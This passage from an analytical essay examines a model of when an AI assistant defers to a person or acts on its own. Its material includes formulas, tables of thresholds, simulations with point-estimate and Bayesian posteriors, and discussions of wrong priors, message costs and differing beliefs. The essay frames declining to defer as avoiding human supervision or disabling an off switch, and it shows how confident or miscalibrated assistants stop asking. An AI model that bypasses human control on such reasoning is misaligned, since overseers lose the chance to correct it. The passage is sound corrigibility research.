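Acting gives the employee u(x), doing nothing gives her u(o), and deferring gives her the utility of whichever she picks. Suppose the inspection is equally likely to be two points better or one point worse than the immediate refund. Acting is then worth an average of 0.5 points more than doing nothing. If the employee makes no mistakes, deferring is worth an average of 1 point more than doing nothing, because she gains two points half the time and loses nothing otherwise. If she makes mistakes with σ = 1, she picks the inspection 92% of the time when it is better and 24% of the time when it is worse. Deferring is then worth 0.80 points more than doing nothing, which is still better than acting.

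In the model, the posterior for the two utilities is approximately normal, and the published formula for deferring has four terms, which involve both posterior means, both variances and the covariance. It becomes much shorter when we measure everything relative to doing nothing. Let

- Δ be the posterior mean of u(x) − u(o), the advantage of x,
- q² be the posterior variance of that advantage,
- s² = q² + 2σ².

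Acting is then worth Δ, doing nothing is worth 0, and deferring is worth

ΔΦ(Δ/s) + (q²/s)φ(Δ/s),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. She picks x with probability Φ(Δ/s), so the first term is what deferring would be worth if her decision were unrelated to how good x really is. The second term is the extra value that comes from her picking x more often when it is better.

If Δ is positive, acting beats doing nothing, and deferring beats acting by

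(q²/s)φ(Δ/s) − ΔΦ(−Δ/s).

If Δ is negative, the assistant compares deferring with doing nothing instead, and the same formula applies with −Δ in place of Δ.

The quantity q is the typical size of the gap error from the fourth section, so it depends on how similar the options are. Suppose Δ = 0.5, σ = 1, and the posterior variance of each utility is 1. If x resembles o and the two utilities have a posterior correlation of 0.875, then q² = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.875 = 0.25, and deferring is worth 0.12 points less than acting. If the utilities are uncorrelated, then q² = 2, and deferring is worth 0.19 points more than acting. The assistant is equally unsure about each option's utility in both cases, but it should defer only when the options are dissimilar.

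### The four cases

Benavoli and colleagues state their main result as four cases, depending on whether the person makes errors and whether the assistant is uncertain. The table shows how much better deferring is than acting when Δ = 0.5.

| | Assistant certain (q² = 0) | Slightly uncertain (q² = 0.25) | Very uncertain (q² = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She makes no errors (σ = 0) | 0 | +0.04 | +0.35 |
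| She makes errors (σ = 1) | −0.18 | −0.12 | +0.19 |

All four follow from the formula:

- If she makes no errors and the assistant is certain, she makes the choice that the assistant would have made, so deferring ties with the best alternative.
- If she makes errors and the assistant is certain, the first term is zero. Only the loss ΔΦ(−Δ/s) remains, so deferring is never optimal unless the two options are equally good.
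- If she makes no errors and the assistant is uncertain, then s = q and the formula becomes q(φ(r) − rΦ(−r)), with r = Δ/q. This is always positive, because φ(r) is the integral of tφ(t) over all t above r, and replacing t by the smaller number r gives rΦ(−r). Deferring is therefore always optimal.
- If she makes errors and the assistant is uncertain, either term can be larger.

They prove the third case with Jensen's inequality. When she makes no errors, deferring gives her the larger of u(x) and u(o), whatever these turn out to be. Acting or doing nothing commits the assistant to one option in advance, so the best it can get is the larger of the two averages. The average of the larger value is at least as big as the larger of the averages, as in the refund example, where the two were 1 and 0.5. The proof holds even if the posterior is not normal.

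The fourth case is the most realistic one. Rearranging the formula shows that deferring is optimal when

q²/s² ≥ rΦ(−r)/φ(r), with r = |Δ|/s.

The left side is the share of the uncertainty about her decision that comes from the assistant's ignorance. The rest comes from her errors. As q² increases, the left side rises toward 1 and the right side falls toward 0. So for any expected advantage and any level of noise, a sufficiently uncertain assistant will defer. The next table shows how uncertain it has to be when σ = 1.

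| Expected advantage of x | Smallest q² at which it defers | Probability at that point that x is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 29% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 22% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 13% |
| 3 | 4.7 | 8% |

In the first row, an assistant just below the threshold acts without asking even though it assigns nearly a 30% probability to x being worse for her. It does so because she would also reject x quite often when x is better.

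A small increase in uncertainty can make deferring look worse. With Δ = 3 and σ = 1, deferring loses 0.05 points when the assistant is certain and 0.07 when q² = 1. When x is clearly better, she almost never chooses wrongly. A little uncertainty adds cases where the options are closer and she makes more mistakes, but few where x is worse. With more uncertainty, at q² = 6, deferring gains 0.05 points.

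Benavoli and colleagues also analyze a person who has a threshold, as in Luce's model, instead of random errors. When she keeps both options, they assign a payoff of both utilities, each reduced by a small penalty for indecision. If the assistant knows that the gap is below her threshold, it does better to choose for her. If it knows that the gap is above her threshold, deferring ties with the best alternative because she never makes a mistake. They conclude that in this model too, the assistant must be uncertain or it will avoid supervision. Their own proposition implies that this is true only for gaps below the threshold.

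The researchers interpret any decision not to defer as avoiding human supervision, and in their earlier paper they interpreted it as disabling the off switch. This fits the original game, where acting means bypassing the person's control. But if an assistant orders an inspection without asking, the employee can still cancel it an hour later, and the model has no move that represents canceling.

### How the assistant picks its proposal

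So far x has been given, but an assistant usually chooses what to propose. Benavoli and colleagues compare three rules for choosing x. The "natural" rule picks the option that would have the highest expected value if the person always chose the better of x and o. The "collaborative" rule allows for the person's errors and picks the option that makes deferring most valuable. The "corporate" rule picks the option she is most likely to accept. They call it that because they think it would generate many messages over repeated interactions, which suits a company that charges by use.

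Suppose σ = 1 and the assistant can propose one of two options. The cautious option has an expected advantage of 0.5 with q² = 0.25, and the bold one has an expected advantage of 0.3 with q² = 4. The person would accept the cautious option 63% of the time and the bold one 55% of the time, so under the corporate rule the assistant proposes the cautious one. But deferring is worth 0.38 for the cautious option and 0.81 for the bold one, so under the collaborative rule the assistant proposes the bold one. It also proposes the bold one under the natural rule.

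The choice of proposal also affects whether the assistant asks. It would carry out the cautious option without asking, since acting is worth 0.5, but it would defer on the bold one. An assistant that looks only for safe improvements may therefore rarely need to consult her, even if it knows no more about what she wants than an assistant that also considers bold ones.

### Why a point estimate never defers

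To check the four cases, Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people. For each, they drew a utility function from a Gaussian process with a random lengthscale and variance, generated 30 noisy preferences with σ = 1, and computed the assistant's best move. They did this with four approximations to the posterior:

- a point estimate, which keeps only the most probable utility function and discards the uncertainty,
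- the Laplace approximation from the third section,
- expectation propagation, which fits a Gaussian by matching means and variances,
- samples from the skewed posterior itself, with no Gaussian approximation.

The assistant never deferred when it used the point estimate. The other three methods led to similar decisions, and those based on samples from the skewed posterior were closest to optimal.

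The result for the point estimate was certain before the simulation began, because a point estimate sets q² to zero and the simulated people made errors, so the second case applies every time. The more informative finding is that approximations to the posterior that need little compute lead to nearly the same decisions as those that need more, at least with 30 preferences and one utility. The reported results cover which moves the assistant chose, but not how much utility people lost as a result. The formula gives an idea of that loss. If the correct posterior has Δ = 0.5 and q² = 2, an assistant that ignores the variance acts, and the person loses an average of 0.19 points compared with being asked.

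They label the point estimate "NN", for neural network, and advise against building assistants on models, such as neural networks, that provide only point predictions. The advice is sound as a warning against using only point predictions, whatever the model. In the simulation, the point estimate came from the same Gaussian process model as the other three methods, with the variance discarded. An assistant that used only the mean of a Gaussian process would never defer either. A neural network can also provide a measure of uncertainty. For example, developers can train several networks on the same choices and use the spread in their predictions of u(x) − u(o) to estimate q. This estimate may be too small, but so may the variance from a Gaussian process with the wrong kernel.

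The second case also covers two different assistants. One knows the person's utility, and by not deferring it saves her from her mistakes, which is worth 0.18 points when Δ = 0.5 and σ = 1. The other has only a point estimate from 30 noisy answers, and it doesn't defer either, although it lacks the knowledge that would justify this.

### The cost of asking

Answering questions takes the employee's time, and the analysis so far has treated that time as free. Benavoli and colleagues add a cost for each message she sends. The cost of the choices she has already reported is the same for all three moves, so it does not affect the decision. Only the extra answer matters, and the assistant defers when the benefit of doing so is at least

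β = γ E|u(o)|,

where γ sets the price of an answer relative to the utility of the status quo. With Δ = 0.5, σ = 1 and q² = 2, the assistant should ask only if an answer costs less than 0.19 points. If it is certain of her utility, deferring can at best tie with its other moves, so any cost at all rules it out, even if she never makes mistakes.

They conclude that someone who values her role as supervisor should not penalise messages. But an employee who has to approve every refund loses time, whether or not the assistant accounts for it. If it doesn't, and she makes no errors, it will ask her about everything. For example, with σ = 0, Δ = 3 and q = 1, it would interrupt her for an expected gain of 0.0004 points.

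Scaling the penalty for asking by the utility of the status quo also causes a problem. Adding ten to every utility changes none of her preferences, but if the status quo was worth one point for certain, the penalty rises from γ to 11γ. If the status quo is worth zero, as in the original off-switch game, there is no penalty. It would be better to scale the penalty by a difference in utility, such as the gap between two options she knows well, because adding a constant leaves differences unchanged.

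### When the prior is wrong

The four cases assume that the assistant's posterior is correct given what it has seen. Critics including Carey and Milli et al. object that the assistant may start with the wrong prior or the wrong model of the person. Benavoli et al. concede in their off-switch paper that the two players are unlikely to share a known prior in practice. They suggest designing priors that favor deferring, especially when the stakes are high, but leave this to future work.

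Benavoli and colleagues answer several criticisms in their later paper, but not this one. The closest they address is the objection that an AI will never have perfect access to a person's preferences. They reply that their model already allows for people sometimes stating the wrong preference. This covers mistakes in a person's answers, but not mistakes in the assistant's assumptions about that person.

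A wrong prior does no harm if the assistant knows that the person makes no errors. It then defers as long as it has any doubt, and she picks the better option whatever the assistant expected. A wrong prior can do harm when the assistant also thinks that she makes mistakes. Suppose it is confident that x is two points better, with q² = 0.25 and σ = 1, when x is actually one point worse. It chooses x without asking, and she loses a point. If it had asked, she would have picked x only 24% of the time, for an average loss of 0.24 points.

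The assistant may also be wrong about σ, for instance because it learned from forced choices that made her look inconsistent. When Δ = 0.5 and q² = 0.5, an assistant that assumes σ = 1 calculates that deferring would lose 0.07 points, so it acts. If her true σ is 0.2, deferring would have gained 0.08 points.

More data does not necessarily help. A smoothness prior can make a learner confident about something the person's answers do not reveal, as the example of the three temperatures in the second section showed. The posterior variance can also shrink when the model is wrong, so the assistant may stop asking before it discovers its mistake. This is the most serious problem for the argument that uncertainty keeps an assistant deferential, because an assistant helping someone who makes errors defers only until it believes it has learned enough.

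A prior that favors deferring would reduce this risk, but it could also make the assistant ask when it should act. Suppose again that Δ = 0.5 and σ = 1. If the assistant reports q² = 0.25 when it should report 2, it acts when it should ask and loses 0.19 points. If it makes the opposite mistake, it asks when it should act and loses 0.12. Overstating the uncertainty is therefore better in this example, and the case for it is stronger when the assistant's action could cause irreversible harm. But the designer still has to decide how much to overstate it, which requires some idea of how wrong the model might be. In the example of the toddler in the car, any overstatement large enough to make the car defer would be too much.

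Benavoli and colleagues also respond to two criticisms of how the assistant updates its beliefs, mainly from a 2025 article by Neth. The first is that exact Bayesian updating is too hard to compute in general. They answer that approximations are better than ignoring uncertainty, and their simulation supports this for small datasets. The second is that an AI system might not update by Bayes' rule, or might not update at all when a person states her preferences. They accept that this problem is important and unresolved.

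### When the two know different things

The assistant and the person may also disagree about the facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a robot that knows a person's utility function exactly could still cause a disaster if it lacks a fact that she knows. Garber and colleagues (2025) build a version of the game in which the two can hold different beliefs, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such differences undermine both the original guarantees and their own.

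Suppose an inspection is worth three points more than an immediate refund if the buyer is lying and one point less if he is honest. The assistant knows these values exactly, and the employee always chooses the best option given her beliefs. She thinks there is a 10% chance that he is lying, so she values the inspection at 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.6 and would refund him immediately. The assistant has seen his earlier claims and puts the chance at 60%, which makes the inspection worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4. By its own calculation, deferring would leave her 1.4 points worse off, even though she is rational in the sense that the four cases require.

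An assistant that is certain about a person's utility can still have reason to defer if she may know facts that it does not. Suppose the assistant knows what the employee values, but she has spoken to the buyer and can tell for certain whether he is lying. She will order an inspection only if he is. By the assistant's calculation, deferring is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is more than acting is worth.

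Benavoli and colleagues reply that the problem comes from separating beliefs from tastes, so that an AI system forms its own beliefs about the world and infers only a person's tastes from her choices. Their model learns a single utility for each option, which already includes her beliefs. In the first version of the example, an assistant using this model would learn that she prefers the immediate refund, and deferring would serve that preference. This restores the guarantee, but only by treating her preference as correct even though it rests on a mistaken belief about the buyer. They accept that the game needs a new analysis in which the person and the assistant have different utilities because their beliefs differ, and leave that for later work.

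One remedy is to show her the buyer's earlier claims before deferring. If she finds them convincing, she will order the inspection, and the assistant loses nothing by asking. If she doesn't, the assistant has to judge whether she is ignoring good evidence or knows something about the buyer that it does not.
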